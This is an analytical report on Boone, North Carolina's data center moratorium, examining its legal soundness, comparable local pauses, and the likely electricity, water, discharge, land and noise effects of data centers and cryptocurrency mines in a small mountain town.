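These weaknesses matter only if someone sues. Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it, and courts must give such cases priority. The town would then have to prove that it followed the required procedure. The developer suing Chatham County has argued that the county's moratorium lacked required findings, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

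Boone's ordinance looks average or slightly better by national standards. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a study of 348 local moratorium texts on data centers, solar farms and other infrastructure, found that fewer than one in four contained the findings that courts expect. Boone at least attempted all four statements. A lawsuit seems unlikely without a disappointed developer. In a statewide survey, Owens found that only five of 52 local governments had faced a court challenge to their most recent moratorium. Courts had upheld two of those moratoriums and struck down one.

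### Projects that a moratorium cannot stop

State law protects developers who have already made some progress. Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, a moratorium does not apply to:

- a project with a valid building permit;
- a project whose special use permit application the town has accepted as complete;
- development under an approved site-specific vesting plan, which locks in the rules for a particular site;
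- development on which the owner has already spent substantial money, in good faith, because of an earlier valid approval;
- a subdivision plat, or map dividing land into lots, that the town accepted for review before it called the hearing on the moratorium.

Boone's draft mentions none of these exemptions, but they apply anyway. A landowner who read only the ordinance would not learn that some projects could continue. Such omissions are common; *Moratorium Nation* found no exemptions in 77% of the texts it examined.

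A developer with a complete application but no permit gets weaker protection. Boone allowed data centers by right in M-1, without a special use permit, so the exemption for those permits would not have covered a developer there. The town could have stopped processing the application until the moratorium ended. The developer could then have chosen the older standards under a rule called permit choice, which survives a moratorium, according to *Hit the Pause Button*, a UNC School of Government guide for local officials.

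In a similar case, Hillsborough adopted a moratorium on asphalt plants in 2003, after someone had applied to build one. The town banned the plants before the moratorium expired and dropped the application. In 2007 the state Supreme Court ordered the town to decide the application under the rules in effect when it was filed. Hillsborough then settled and paid the applicant, according to Owens.

The same thing could have happened in Boone if a developer had filed a complete application during the 26 days between the council's February vote to prepare a moratorium and its vote to adopt one.

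### Would a server room count?

The draft does not define "data center," "data processing facility" or "similar use," and it sets no minimum size. If Boone read "data center" as broadly as Charlotte does, to include even an IT closet, it could not approve a new dental office with a rack of servers.

The council almost certainly did not mean to cover a dentist's server closet. The dentist would be applying to open an office, and the servers would be a minor part of it. The concerns in the draft also hardly apply to a closet of servers, and North Carolina courts generally read unclear zoning restrictions in favor of the landowner. The moratorium should not apply to a server room that serves the business around it.

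Stand-alone buildings are harder to classify. UNC School of Government's *Data Centers and Zoning in North Carolina* points out that university campuses and suburban office parks have long had mid-sized data centers. If a hospital or university in Boone wanted a separate building for its computers, the ordinance's wording would seem to cover it, even if the building used little water and made hardly any noise. Planning staff would also have to decide whether an internet provider's equipment hut counts as a "data processing facility," and the draft gives them no test to apply.

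A narrow definition encourages developers to call their project something else or switch uses, as the mine at Marble did. The vague phrase "similar use" makes that less worthwhile, but a town can include such a phrase and still define its terms. The City of Boiling Spring Lakes (2026), for example, defined "data center" in its one-year moratorium. *Moratorium Nation* found that 59% of the texts it studied did not define the use they restricted.

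### Where other governments drew the line

In August 2026, Durham County's commissioners adopted a nine-month moratorium that covers only new data centers larger than 100,000 square feet and expansions that would bring a data center above that size. Jones (2026) explains in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium* that the board had considered banning all data centers but worried about companies that needed smaller ones, particularly around Research Triangle Park. The county has an estimated 15 to 20 data centers, mostly private ones for a single company or small sites close to their users.

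Durham's limit of about 2.3 acres of floor space, the area of more than 300 forty-foot shipping containers, would suit Boone badly. A cryptocurrency mine with a dozen containers would be far below the limit but could still be loud and use a lot of power.

Electricity use is a better measure for a small town. According to ABC11's *Cary approves temporary pause on data center development* (2026), Cary, a suburb of Raleigh, first proposed to exempt data centers using less than 25 megawatts, then lowered the limit to one megawatt before the vote. By Watauga County staff's conversion, 25 megawatts would supply 17,500 homes, more than twice the number in Boone. A one-megawatt exemption in Boone would have allowed server rooms and small institutional buildings while stopping most commercial projects. The two-megawatt threshold in Clay County's permanent ban would have worked similarly.

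Even with the exemption, Cary council member Carissa Johnson was "a little uncomfortable" with a blanket pause in a town that promotes technology. Boone's council recorded no such discussion in February, and nobody raised the question of size.

| Place | Length of pause | Latest end date | Treatment of small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone | 12 months | March 22, 2027 | No exemption in the draft |
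| Orange County | One year | April 2027 | Covers "large-scale" operations |
| Durham County | Nine months | May 2027 | Exempt below 100,000 square feet |
| Charlotte | 150 days, then an extension | October 18, 2027 | No exemption mentioned |
| Cary | 18 months | February 2028 | Exempt below one megawatt |
| Surry County | 60 days, then two years | Mid-2028 | No exemption mentioned |

The Orange County (2026) announcement gives no numerical threshold for "large-scale," so that county may have some of the same trouble as Boone with borderline cases. The Surry County dates come from WFAE's *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium*.

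### Is one year the legal maximum?

George reportedly said that one year was the longest moratorium the law allowed, but the remark does not appear in the February minutes or in the stories about the vote in The Appalachian and Watauga Online. The closest statement in the minutes is his reply to Virginia Roseman that he would support one year, and the minutes contain no legal advice on the question. He may have been repeating something Meade told him elsewhere, or someone may have reported his preference as a statement about the law.

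North Carolina law ties a moratorium's length to the time a town needs and sets no one-year cap or other numerical limit. Cary and Surry County both went past a year. With its extension, Charlotte's moratorium could last a little over 16 months, and Buncombe County's pause on cryptocurrency mines lasted nearly two years. Owens found three moratoriums longer than a year among the 52 in the survey, including one of 22 months. These examples show that several local governments have not treated one year as a hard limit, but they do not prove that a judge would uphold an 18-month pause in Boone.

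The belief is understandable, though, because some states, including Minnesota, do cap moratoria at one year. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* notes that a year is "often the maximum allowed by state legislation." In Clyde, an attorney named Lay told residents who wanted longer restrictions that case law and General Assembly guidance limited a moratorium to roughly a year, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*.

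Court decisions also make one year a fairly safe length. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld a one-year pause on asphalt plants and other polluting industries in neighboring Ashe County. The ruling predates the current statute, so the court did not consider the requirement for four written statements. The same year, the US Supreme Court considered two moratoriums that had stopped building on sensitive land near Lake Tahoe for a total of 32 months. Landowners argued that any such halt, however short, amounted to taking their property without compensation. The court disagreed and told judges to weigh each case on its facts, but it added that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism." Boone's position is stronger than the Tahoe agency's because owners of M-1 land can still use it for other kinds of manufacturing.

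If George meant that a longer pause would be legally riskier, he was right. But older practice suggests that Boone might not need a full year. Owens found that 69% of the moratoriums in the survey lasted six months or less, including extensions. Boone had itself adopted two moratoriums between September 2005 and the survey, which ended in early 2009.

Recent experience with data centers supports the longer period. Charlotte planned to finish in 150 days, half for study and half for changing its code, but needed an extension even with a large city's staff. Durham's planners began their research before the county adopted its pause and still expected to need until May 2027. A year has become the usual choice. Mooresville, north of Charlotte, adopted a 12-month moratorium in early November, according to WSOC-TV's *Mooresville approves 12-month ban on new data centers* (2026). Public Radio East's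 *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) also lists 12-month pauses in Chatham County and Apex. Twelve months is reasonable for a small planning department like Boone's, and the town could easily have explained why in the ordinance.

### Extending the pause

The council can extend the moratorium only if the town has taken every reasonable and feasible step it promised in the original ordinance and "new facts and conditions" justify more time. The extension must again include the four written statements and explain what has changed.

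Missing the deadline alone would therefore not justify an extension. If staff never held the promised workshop, for instance, the council would have trouble showing that it had done everything feasible. A new state law or a court ruling that forced planners to rewrite their draft would be a much better reason. Legislators wrote these limits because they feared that towns would renew short moratoriums indefinitely. Extensions are still fairly common. Owens found them in 15 of 52 cases, usually for two or three months.

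Surry County extended its moratorium from 60 days to two years, and its attorney said the extension required commissioners to appoint a steering committee to research data centers. Boone could seek a much shorter extension, but even one month would require another public hearing, with the first newspaper notice at least ten days before it. The council would have to finish all of this by March 22, 2027, to avoid a gap in which developers could apply under the old rules.

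## Electricity and water: the town's two main worries and the evidence

The case for the moratorium rested mostly on electricity and water. According to the Town of Boone minutes, Andy Hill of MountainTrue told the council on February 25 that data centers need "tremendous amounts" of both, and that the region's clean, cool water made the region especially vulnerable. Mayor George told The Appalachian that it "cannot be overstated" how much a data center would strain Boone's "small utility." MountainTrue warned residents that data centers could use millions of gallons of water and raise electricity bills.

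Nobody compared these claims with Boone's own numbers before the vote. The available figures support the worry about electricity much more strongly than the worry about water, at least for a data center small enough to fit in town.

### Who supplies the electricity

Appalachian State University, not the town, owns and runs New River Light and Power, a small nonprofit utility that serves the university and nearly 9,000 homes and businesses in and around Boone. Since January 2022, the utility has bought its power from a wholesale supplier, Carolina Power Partners. The North Carolina Utilities Commission regulates its rates.

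Blue Ridge Energy, a cooperative with more than 70,000 members, serves much of the surrounding region. State law and an agreement between Blue Ridge and New River Light & Power divide the territory, according to the Boone Area Chamber of Commerce's *New River Light & Power Company*, so which utility supplied a data center would depend largely on its address. The council cannot set either utility's rates or order it to turn a customer away, so its main tool is zoning.

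New River is a small utility. The North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Notice to the Public* (2026) describes a rate increase that would bring in $7,572,178 a year through a uniform charge of $0.034795 per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the revenue by the charge gives annual sales of about 217,600 megawatt-hours, or an average load of about 25 megawatts.

The peak load is higher than the average load, because people use more power on a cold morning than on a mild night. For a small utility with many homes, the average is often 50% to 60% of the peak, which would put New River's peak roughly between 41 and 50 megawatts. Town planners can check this estimate against a public dataset, *New River Light and Power Data* (2025), which has more than 12 years of hourly records for the utility's five substations.

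### What ten megawatts would mean

A data center that draws a constant 10 megawatts uses 87,600 megawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year. The table compares three loads with New River's estimated sales and with a peak of 45 megawatts, the middle of the estimated range.

| Constant load | Annual use | Compared with New River's sales | Compared with its estimated peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 8,760 MWh | 4% | 2% |
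| 10 MW | 87,600 MWh | 40% | 22% |
| 100 MW | 876,000 MWh | Four times as much | More than twice as much |

So a single 10-megawatt customer would use 40% as much electricity as the university and all the utility's other customers combined, which makes George's remark fair. Yet Watauga County staff set 10 megawatts as the upper limit of their "small" category, as Watauga Online's *Watauga County Commissioners Meet Tuesday* (2026) reported in April. Staff wrote that a mid-size facility, between 10 and 100 megawatts, could rival the demand of a rural cooperative's entire service area.

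A 100-megawatt project would require New River to buy five times as much power as it does now and build a delivery system larger than its current one. A developer with a project that size would almost certainly look for a site near a big transmission line instead, so the comparison with New River is not very useful at that scale.

Some industry statistics make projects of that size seem more typical than they are. The American Public Power Association's *From Load Growth to Grid Impact* (2026), a presentation for community-owned utilities, puts the average data center load at 300 megawatts, which cannot be the average for all data centers. The presentation also attributes about 5% of US electricity use to data centers, or roughly 23,000 megawatts. That is enough for fewer than 80 sites using 300 megawatts each, and North Carolina alone has at least 93 data centers.

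The effect on the grid also depends on when a customer uses power. In its last general rate case, New River proposed a credit for customers of two megawatts or more who could cut at least 75% of their demand during the utility's monthly peak, according to a notice from the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2023). A cryptocurrency mine could do this fairly easily, because shutting off its machines for an hour costs only an hour's income. It would be much harder for a data center that serves hospitals or banks. Either customer's annual use would barely change, so the credit would help with peak demand but do little to reduce emissions.

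### How a large customer can raise other people's bills

Boone residents had a new reason to worry about their electricity bills. On February 23, two days before the council first discussed data centers, the North Carolina Utilities Commission issued the notice of New River's rate increase. From March 1, the monthly bill for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours would rise 31.3%, from $111.16 to $145.95. The university's own rate went up 43.4%.

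The entire increase came from the cost of wholesale power. The notice does not connect the increase with data centers, and the February 25 minutes do not mention it. But it shows how a supplier's costs reach everyone in town, because New River spreads them evenly over every kilowatt-hour it sells.

Spreading costs evenly this way could raise household bills if a data center arrived. Suppose New River needed an extra 87,600 megawatt-hours a year and paid two cents more per kilowatt-hour for it than for the rest of its power. The added cost would be about $1.75 million a year. Spread over all of New River's sales, including those to the data center, that would add about $5.70 a month to the household bill in the commission's example. If the data center paid the full price of its own supply, the household would pay nothing extra.

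Other customers can also bear the cost of new equipment. *Large loads*, a guide from the Colorado utility Platte River Power Authority, explains that a customer needing more than 10 megawatts often wants all of it at once and in one place, which can require a new substation or transmission line. New River cited a new substation among its reasons for requesting a 13.97% increase in revenue in December 2022, according to the North Carolina Utilities Commission's *New River Light and Power Company*.

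The danger is greatest if the customer leaves early or never opens. Regulators call the unpaid investment a stranded cost, and the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) looked at how other states deal with it. For example, if New River spent $10 million to connect a data center that closed with $8 million still owing, recovering that from everyone else over ten years would cost the same household about $3.70 a month before interest. That is much less than the $34.79 increase in March, though residents could fairly object to paying it.

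A data center can also lower other customers' bills, depending largely on its contract with the utility. If a 10-megawatt customer covered the full cost of serving it and paid another half a cent per kilowatt-hour toward the utility's existing lines and offices, it would contribute $438,000 a year that other customers now pay.

Utilities and regulators have been writing stricter contracts quickly. CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, reported that a national database listed 53 special tariffs for large customers that utilities had proposed or regulators had approved for 2025. These tariffs try to make the new customer carry the risk:

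- South Carolina's electric cooperatives require contracts of at least 15 years from customers of 20 megawatts or more, along with prepayment for upgrades, a security deposit and monthly minimums, according to Who's On The Move's *SC Electric Cooperatives Move to Shield Residents from Big-Tech Energy Costs*.
- Virginia regulators set a 14-year term and minimum charges of 85% of contracted demand for power lines and 60% for generation, as the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force's *Interim Report* (2026) and its related papers describe. The rules cover customers of 25 megawatts or more, so one that reserved 100 megawatts and used 20 would still pay for 85 megawatts of lines.
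- The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, included a new upfront cost for large customers in a rate change that took effect on October 1, 2026, according to WFAE's *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026).

Boone could not adopt these rules unchanged, because the South Carolina and Virginia thresholds are both too high to cover a customer using 40% as much power as New River now sells. The two-megawatt threshold in New River's own proposal for a peak-hour credit is much closer to the right scale. New River asked the state in June 2026 to approve changes to its general service rules and invited comments until July 20, according to a customer letter from New River Light and Power (2026). People in Boone could ask for deposits and minimum charges in a proceeding of that kind.

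MountainTrue told residents that utilities "often" pass the cost of upgrades on to households. Utilities do usually recover their costs this way, but MountainTrue left out these protections. How well they work is still uncertain because most are so new. The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* reported that California lawmakers ordered a study of whether data centers shift costs to other customers, with findings due by January 1, 2027. A North Carolina bill would also address the costs.

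The moratorium protects Boone from the cost of local upgrades, but data centers elsewhere could still raise the town's electricity costs. Duke Energy, the state's largest utility, expects demand on its North Carolina systems to grow between 16% and 60% over 15 years, according to the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force. If data centers in Rowan County or Lenoir push up the regional price of power, New River may have to pay more when it next negotiates a supply contract.

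### Where Boone gets its water

The North Carolina Division of Water Quality's *New River Basin Plan* (2011) lists the South Fork New River and Winklers Creek as Boone's water sources. Appalachian State has a separate supply on Norris Branch. Because the town uses surface water, a data center connected to its system would not directly lower the "local water tables" that MountainTrue warned about, although one that drilled its own wells could.

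The town has since added an intake on the New River at Brownwood. Its older intakes and treatment plant could handle three million gallons a day, and a 2004 study found that the town would need more. Engineers considered 27 possible sources, some as far away as Watauga Lake and the Yadkin Valley, before choosing Brownwood. The enlarged plant can treat 4.5 million gallons a day. The project cost just over $42 million, the most the town had ever spent on a public project, according to Ham's *Town of Boone Honors Current and Former Employees*. Officials expected the new source to meet the town's needs for 50 years.

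How much of that capacity is spare depends on current use. In 1997, Boone and one other system together took about 1.77 million gallons a day from local rivers, according to an old plan from the North Carolina Division of Water Resources. Communities often use around 100 gallons per resident per day, including shops and restaurants. At that rate, Boone would now use about two million gallons a day. The real figure is probably somewhat lower because the university has a separate supply. The town reports its use to the state, so staff could quickly replace this rough estimate with an exact number.

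Stream flow, as well as the treatment plant's capacity, limits how much water Boone can use. The same state plan required the town to leave at least four cubic feet of water per second, about 2.6 million gallons a day, in the South Fork below its older intake during a severe drought. Winklers Creek had a smaller minimum. In a dry summer, the town could have plenty of treatment capacity and still have to be careful about how much it took from the river.

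### Hurricane Helene and the drought of 2026

Alex Edgerton, the resident who spoke in February, connected the danger to Boone's water supply with Hurricane Helene. Between 10 and 21 inches of rain fell on Watauga County during the storm and just before it, according to WKSK's *Area leaders focus on recovery from Helene* (2024). Washouts and shifting ground broke water mains in several neighborhoods, and many customers had little or no water pressure for about three days. By September 30, 2024, the treatment plant was fully working and the town had refilled its storage tanks, according to Watauga Online's *Town of Boone Boil Water Advisory Has Been Lifted* (2024).

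Helene mainly damaged the pipes, so it is weak evidence about whether Boone has enough water for a new customer. The storm also broke the emergency connection to the neighboring town of Blowing Rock. Boone needs that backup because it has one main treatment plant, and the need would be greater if the town served a data center whose servers overheat when the water stops. Any review of a proposed data center should cover how it would handle a water outage.

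On June 25, 2026, three months after the vote, the town announced mandatory water restrictions starting July 1 because of the state's worst drought since 2007. Repeat offenders faced fines of up to $500, according to The Appalachian's *Town of Boone enacts water restrictions amid drought*. The university's reservoir still had enough water, so the campus had no mandatory limits.

The town's water restrictions might not have stopped the data centers that use the most water. WSOC-TV (2026) reported that customers could not operate "water-cooled equipment that does not recycle water." A cooling tower recycles most of its water and loses the rest to evaporation, so an operator could argue that the ban did not apply. A rule requiring large customers to use less cooling water during a drought would be more useful. WSOC-TV's *Boone eases water restrictions* reported that the town later returned to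 voluntary measures, including advice to limit the hours of water-cooled air conditioning.

### How much water would a data center use?

An evaporative system that removed all the heat from a 10-megawatt site would lose about 92,000 gallons of water a day. Data centers usually use less. Microsoft reported that its data centers used an average of 0.30 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in its 2024 fiscal year, down from 0.49 in 2021. At the 2024 rate, a 10-megawatt site would use about 19,000 gallons a day.

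| Cooling | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation removes all the heat | 92,000 gallons a day | 920,000 gallons a day |
| Microsoft's 2024 average | 19,000 gallons a day | 190,000 gallons a day |
| Closed loop with dry radiators | Very little after the first fill | Very little after the first fill |

The Microsoft average covers buildings with different kinds of cooling in different climates, so it is only a rough guide to what one site in Boone would need. The 92,000 gallons would take about 2% of the treatment plant's capacity. A 100-megawatt site would take 20%, which would be a serious problem in a drought.

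An evaporative system also needs water beyond what it evaporates. Minerals build up as the water evaporates, so the operator regularly drains some of the remaining water and replaces it. If the operator drains one gallon for every four that evaporate, a 10-megawatt site needs about 115,000 gallons a day. Boone's last expansion cost about $28 for each added gallon of daily treatment capacity. At that rate, replacing the capacity the site uses would cost around $3.2 million, which the town could charge to a developer.

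MountainTrue did not give a time period for its "millions of gallons." A one-megawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would use more than three million gallons a year, so the claim is true for even a small data center. The same amount sounds less alarming as a daily figure of about 9,000 gallons, which is what a few dozen households use.

Closed-loop cooling can avoid almost all of this water use. In December 2024 Microsoft announced that its newest design recirculates the water from the first fill and evaporates none for cooling, saving more than 125 million liters a year at each data center, or about 90,000 gallons a day. The figure is the company's own estimate, but it is close to the amount a 10-megawatt site would lose to evaporation.

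Reducing the water used for cooling can increase electricity use. A dry radiator can't cool a liquid below the temperature of the surrounding air, as evaporating water can. When the outside air is too warm for the servers, a closed-loop system has to run a chiller, which uses compressors much like those in a refrigerator. A chiller typically moves four to six units of heat for each unit of electricity, so removing 10 megawatts of heat would take roughly another two megawatts of power while the chiller ran.

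Boone's cool weather would limit the hours the chillers run, and some newer AI servers can be cooled with warmer liquid, which reduces those hours further. If New River's demand peaks in winter, as it does for many mountain utilities whose customers heat with electricity, the chillers would run mostly when the grid had spare capacity. A closed-loop requirement therefore looks like a good tradeoff for Boone. It would still increase the site's annual electricity use, and steam power plants elsewhere may consume more water to generate that electricity.

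### Hot discharge, coolants and trout

Hill said that data center discharge could include "superheated water." Taken literally, this is wrong. Superheated water is water that pressure keeps liquid above 212°F. Cooling water usually leaves servers at around 80 to 120°F, and computer chips would fail long before they could superheat it. The minutes paraphrase his remarks, so the word may have been the clerk's, or Hill may have meant "very hot."

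His concern about warm water has a better basis. Trout need cold streams because their bodies use more oxygen as they warm up, while warmer water holds less of it. Water at 77°F holds about 18% less oxygen than water at 59°F. Brook trout, the native species in these mountains, start to suffer above about 68°F. Small headwater streams are the most sensitive because they have little water to dilute the heat.

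Modern data centers rarely put their heat into rivers. Evaporative towers and dry radiators release nearly all of it into the air. A site could put all its heat into the South Fork only by sending river water past its equipment once and returning it warm. At the river's drought minimum of four cubic feet per second, a one-megawatt site that did this would warm the water by about 3.8°F. A ten-megawatt site would warm it ten times as much, which would kill most of the fish.

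An operator would also need a permit to discharge water directly into a stream. The permit limits pollutants and temperature so that the stream continues to meet state standards. In North Carolina's trout waters, heated discharges may raise the temperature by no more than 0.9°F and never above 68°F. In other mountain waters, the limits are about 5°F and 84°F. The North Carolina Administrative Code classifies parts of the Middle Fork and East Fork, which feed the South Fork near Boone, as trout waters, so the discharge in the one-megawatt example would be illegal there.

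An operator would more likely drain water from a cooling tower into the sewer. Boone's wastewater plant discharges to a stretch of the South Fork that the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality's *Public Notice* (2026) lists as class C, without a trout designation. Federal rules forbid businesses from sending a treatment plant wastewater that heats the incoming flow above 104°F or interferes with treatment. A 10-megawatt site would drain about 23,000 gallons a day. If that water were 30°F warmer than the rest of the sewage, and the plant received two million gallons a day, it would raise the average temperature of the incoming sewage by about a third of a degree.

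The plant won a national award for complete compliance with its permit, according to Watauga Online's *Town of Boone's Jimmy Smith Wastewater Treatment Plant Receives National Award* (2025). That permit is up for renewal, and the state took comments until September 14, 2026. A larger data center would be harder for the plant to handle, since ten times as much drained water could warm the flow by about 3°F and would add concentrated minerals and the chemicals that operators use to prevent corrosion and algae.

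MountainTrue cited the Pigeon River in Canton, which recovered quickly once the paper mill's wastewater stopped changing its temperature and chemistry, according to Smoky Mountain News. The recovery is good evidence that such discharges can harm a mountain river, but it is weaker evidence about data centers because a paper mill releases far more wastewater than a closed cooling loop does.

Hill's answer about coolants confused an accident with normal operation. Many closed loops contain water mixed with glycol, an antifreeze, and chemicals that prevent corrosion. The liquid stays in the pipes unless it leaks or someone drains it. A leak into soil could reach groundwater and then a stream, as Hill said. Ethylene glycol is poisonous and propylene glycol is much less so, but bacteria that break down either one can use up the oxygen that fish need. Plaag's question about where old coolant goes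 was more practical. Boone could require leak detection, a basin large enough to catch a spill, and a written disposal plan.

The minutes record no evidence for Hill's claim that chemical cooling is unsustainable, and companies have kept choosing closed loops for new sites. The claim also left the council with an awkward choice, because closed loops are the most obvious way to avoid the heavy water use he had warned about.

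### What the town's plans say about growth and climate

Boone's planners tied the moratorium to two town plans but did not calculate how a data center would affect the plans' climate goals. The Climate Action Plan, which covers the town government and the wider community, aims to make Boone a leader in "clean and local energy" and to make its buildings highly efficient. It ranks community transportation as the area where action would have the most impact, followed by energy use in buildings. The staff report also cited the plan's water conservation program, Every Drop Counts.

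A rough calculation makes the planners' case stronger than their report did. A modern gas power plant emits around 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so supplying a constant 10-megawatt load with gas would emit about 35,000 metric tons a year, or 1.75 tons per resident.

The operator could buy renewable power. New River sells it in blocks of 250 kilowatt-hours for $7.24 a month, according to the North Carolina Utilities Commission. Covering a 10-megawatt load would take 29,200 blocks a month and cost about $2.5 million a year, if the utility could find that much to sell.

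One reasonable objection to using a local emissions target to keep out a data center is that the company could build in another county. Boone's total would be lower, but the atmosphere would get the same pollution, or slightly more if the other site is hotter and needs more cooling. County staff listed cool temperatures among the features that might attract developers to Watauga. But a town has to answer for the goals it has adopted, and if a single building undid years of work, it would be hard to ask residents to keep making sacrifices.

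Boone Next, the comprehensive plan, provides less clear grounds for opposing data centers. Under Planning Principle 9, new projects should minimize energy use, use renewable energy "where feasible" and protect streams and steep slopes. But the growth policy prioritizes infill and redevelopment inside the town limits, and its aims include support for economic development and "fiscal balance." A developer who wanted to reuse an old M-1 building, with closed-loop cooling and a contract for solar power, could cite quite a lot of the plan in support.

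The passages in the Town of Boone report set no limit on how much electricity or water a building may use, but they do direct officials to consider the planning principles whenever they change the development code. To make the plans binding on developers, the new text amendment would need numerical limits, such as a cap on cooling water per megawatt, and a requirement for written confirmation from the utility that it can supply the site.

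## Noise, land, jobs and taxes: how the other arguments fit a mountain town

Boone is too small and too steep for most of the data centers that make national news. In July 2025 Tim Futrelle, then the mayor, said the town had just over six square miles to grow in, "and we've almost got that filled up," according to WFDD's *Boone adopts long-term plan for growth* (2025). A small data center or a cryptocurrency mine could still fit, and the arguments about noise, jobs and taxes are quite different at that size.

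### What could fit in Boone

Recent data center projects have used 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, according to *Defining Data Centers* (2026), Central Pines Regional Council's guide for local governments around Raleigh. Utilities now get requests to connect AI campuses of 300 to 1,000 megawatts. At those ratios, such a campus would need between 150 and 1,500 acres. Boone covers about 3,900 acres.

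The edge data center, at the other extreme, is a small facility close to its users. REBIC (2026), a real-estate industry group in the Charlotte area, contrasts a 30,000-square-foot edge site inside an office building with a hyperscale campus a hundred times larger.

Cryptocurrency mines can also be compact. PrimeBlock's mine near Murphy, in Cherokee County, took up only a few acres of farmland. The company reported about 110 megawatts of capacity in late 2021 and had about a dozen sites in three states by early 2023, which works out to roughly nine megawatts per site.

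| Facility | Approximate land | Could it fit in Boone? |
|---|---|---|
| Edge data center | Part of an office building | Easily |
| Cryptocurrency mine, 9 MW | A few acres | Yes, on level ground |
| Data center, 10 MW | 5–15 acres | Possibly, most likely in an old industrial building |
| Data center, 100 MW | 50–150 acres | Very unlikely |
| AI campus, 300 MW or more | 150 acres or more | Practically impossible |

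Before the moratorium, data centers were allowed only in the M-1 district. The staff report did not give the district's acreage or the amount of level land in it. Town maps mark slopes of 30% to 50% as steep and anything above that as very steep. On a 30% slope, the ground under a building 200 feet deep rises 60 feet from front to back, so the builder has to cut far into the hillside or pile up a lot of fill. Flat land in the mountains tends to lie along streams, where part of it floods.

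One Town of Boone map shows a vacant 3.4-acre lot near US 421, with M-1 land close by. The lot has steep and very steep slopes. It is zoned residential, so a data center could not have been built there, but it gives some idea of the terrain.

A developer could avoid the slope problem by reusing an industrial building. In Marble, Core Scientific put a cryptocurrency mine in a former thread factory of about 250,000 square feet (roughly six acres). The site uses as much power as a medium-sized town, according to WHQR's *Cherokee County residents were upset about crypto mines* (2026). So a shortage of land would not necessarily keep out a very large electricity user. In Boone, the size of the local utility would limit such a project more than land would.

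Watauga County staff were more worried about developers. Before an April hearing, they wrote that cool temperatures, available land and regional fiber-optic lines made the county more attractive than many people realized, Watauga Online reported. But they were describing the whole county, which has far more open land than the town.

Boone's cool air is also a smaller advantage than it seems. Suppose it let a 10-megawatt site switch off two megawatts of chillers for 4,000 more hours a year than a site in the warmer Piedmont. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the operator would save $800,000 a year. But New River Light and Power's rate increase in March 2026 would cost the same site about $3 million a year. Cryptocurrency miners care even more about the price of power, and cheap hydroelectricity probably drew them to Cherokee County.

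A hyperscale campus in Boone was therefore very unlikely, with or without a moratorium, while a mine or a modest data center was possible.

### The noise in Cherokee County

The mine on Harshaw Road, near Murphy, started up around September 2021 in a former cornfield, with no sound barriers. Weir reported for CNN, in *How the blare of a crypto mine woke up this Blue Ridge*, that next-door neighbor Mike Lugiewicz measured between 55 and 85 decibels in the yard, depending on the weather. More than 30% of Lugiewicz's readings were above 60 decibels, according to The Rural Blog (2023). The National Park Service estimates that the expected level in the area is around 41 decibels.

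The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of ten decibels means ten times the sound energy, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. Noise at 60 decibels therefore has almost 80 times the energy of noise at 41 and sounds nearly four times as loud. Kurt Fristrup, a former Park Service scientist, compared the noise near Lugiewicz's home to living beside a very busy road without the normal pulses in traffic.

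Lugiewicz wanted the mine gone, so these readings are not independent, but they are consistent with another resident's. That resident reported 50 to 55 decibels about three-quarters of a mile from the mine, according to the Cherokee Scout. In open air, sound from a small source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. At that rate, the resident's figures correspond to 74 to 79 decibels at 250 feet, within the range Lugiewicz measured.

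The mine's operator paid sound engineers from Atlanta to take readings at a dozen or more places, including residents' homes. The county had planned its own study at the same sites. In January 2022 the commissioners postponed it until the company finished its sound walls, the Cherokee Scout reported. A year later the mine had walls on only two sides and construction had stopped.

Phoebe Thompson, one of the neighbors, told commissioners that she wore earplugs to sleep in midwinter, even with every window shut. Legally blind residents said the noise interfered with the hearing they relied on for daily tasks. Lugiewicz put the house up for sale. During rolling blackouts at Christmas 2022, residents lost heat for up to an hour at a time while, they said, the mine kept running.

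The county attorney, Darryl Brown, drafted an ordinance in December 2021 that would have capped any sound lasting an hour or more at 50 decibels beyond the property line. A first offense would have carried a fine of no more than $50. A month later Brown advised against adopting it, saying it had too many exceptions and that the penalties would not deter a corporation. Many residents opposed any noise ordinance because it might also restrict things they enjoyed, such as racing cars and shooting. The board eventually rejected the draft 4–1, according to the Cherokee Scout.

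In January 2023 the commissioners voted 5–0 to ask state and federal officials to ban or regulate the mines. A year later, Commissioner Ben Adams said the county had turned to land-use rules to keep new mines out (WFAE, *In Murphy, North Carolina's western-most town, cryptomining noise prompts new regulations*, 2024). WHQR found no land-use restrictions in April 2026, so those rules either did not last or did little. A land-use ordinance would have exempted existing mines anyway, as Brown had warned in the Cherokee Scout.

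This is good evidence that an open-air mine can make life miserable for its neighbors. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in Boone, because Cherokee County had no zoning and its attorney called the existing noise ordinance "completely unenforceable." Boone's manufacturing rules already covered noise, though the town had never applied them to hundreds of fans running all night.

### Why sound carries in a valley

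Adams lived about a quarter of a mile from the mine, with mountains in between, and could hear it from the front door on cold mornings. The weather explains much of this. On a sunny day, the ground warms the air just above it. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the sound waves bend upward, away from listeners. On a calm, clear night, the ground cools and cold air settles in the valley under a warmer layer. The waves then bend down, so the same machine can be much louder a mile away at dawn than at noon.

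Hillsides make this worse. A house above a mine may have a direct line to the fans over any wall, with no trees or ground between to absorb the sound. Slopes and hard surfaces also reflect it. Neighbors on Harshaw Road complained that the first wall bounced the noise toward homes on the unprotected sides. Because a mountain valley is quiet at night, people hear a steady hum that they wouldn't notice in a city.

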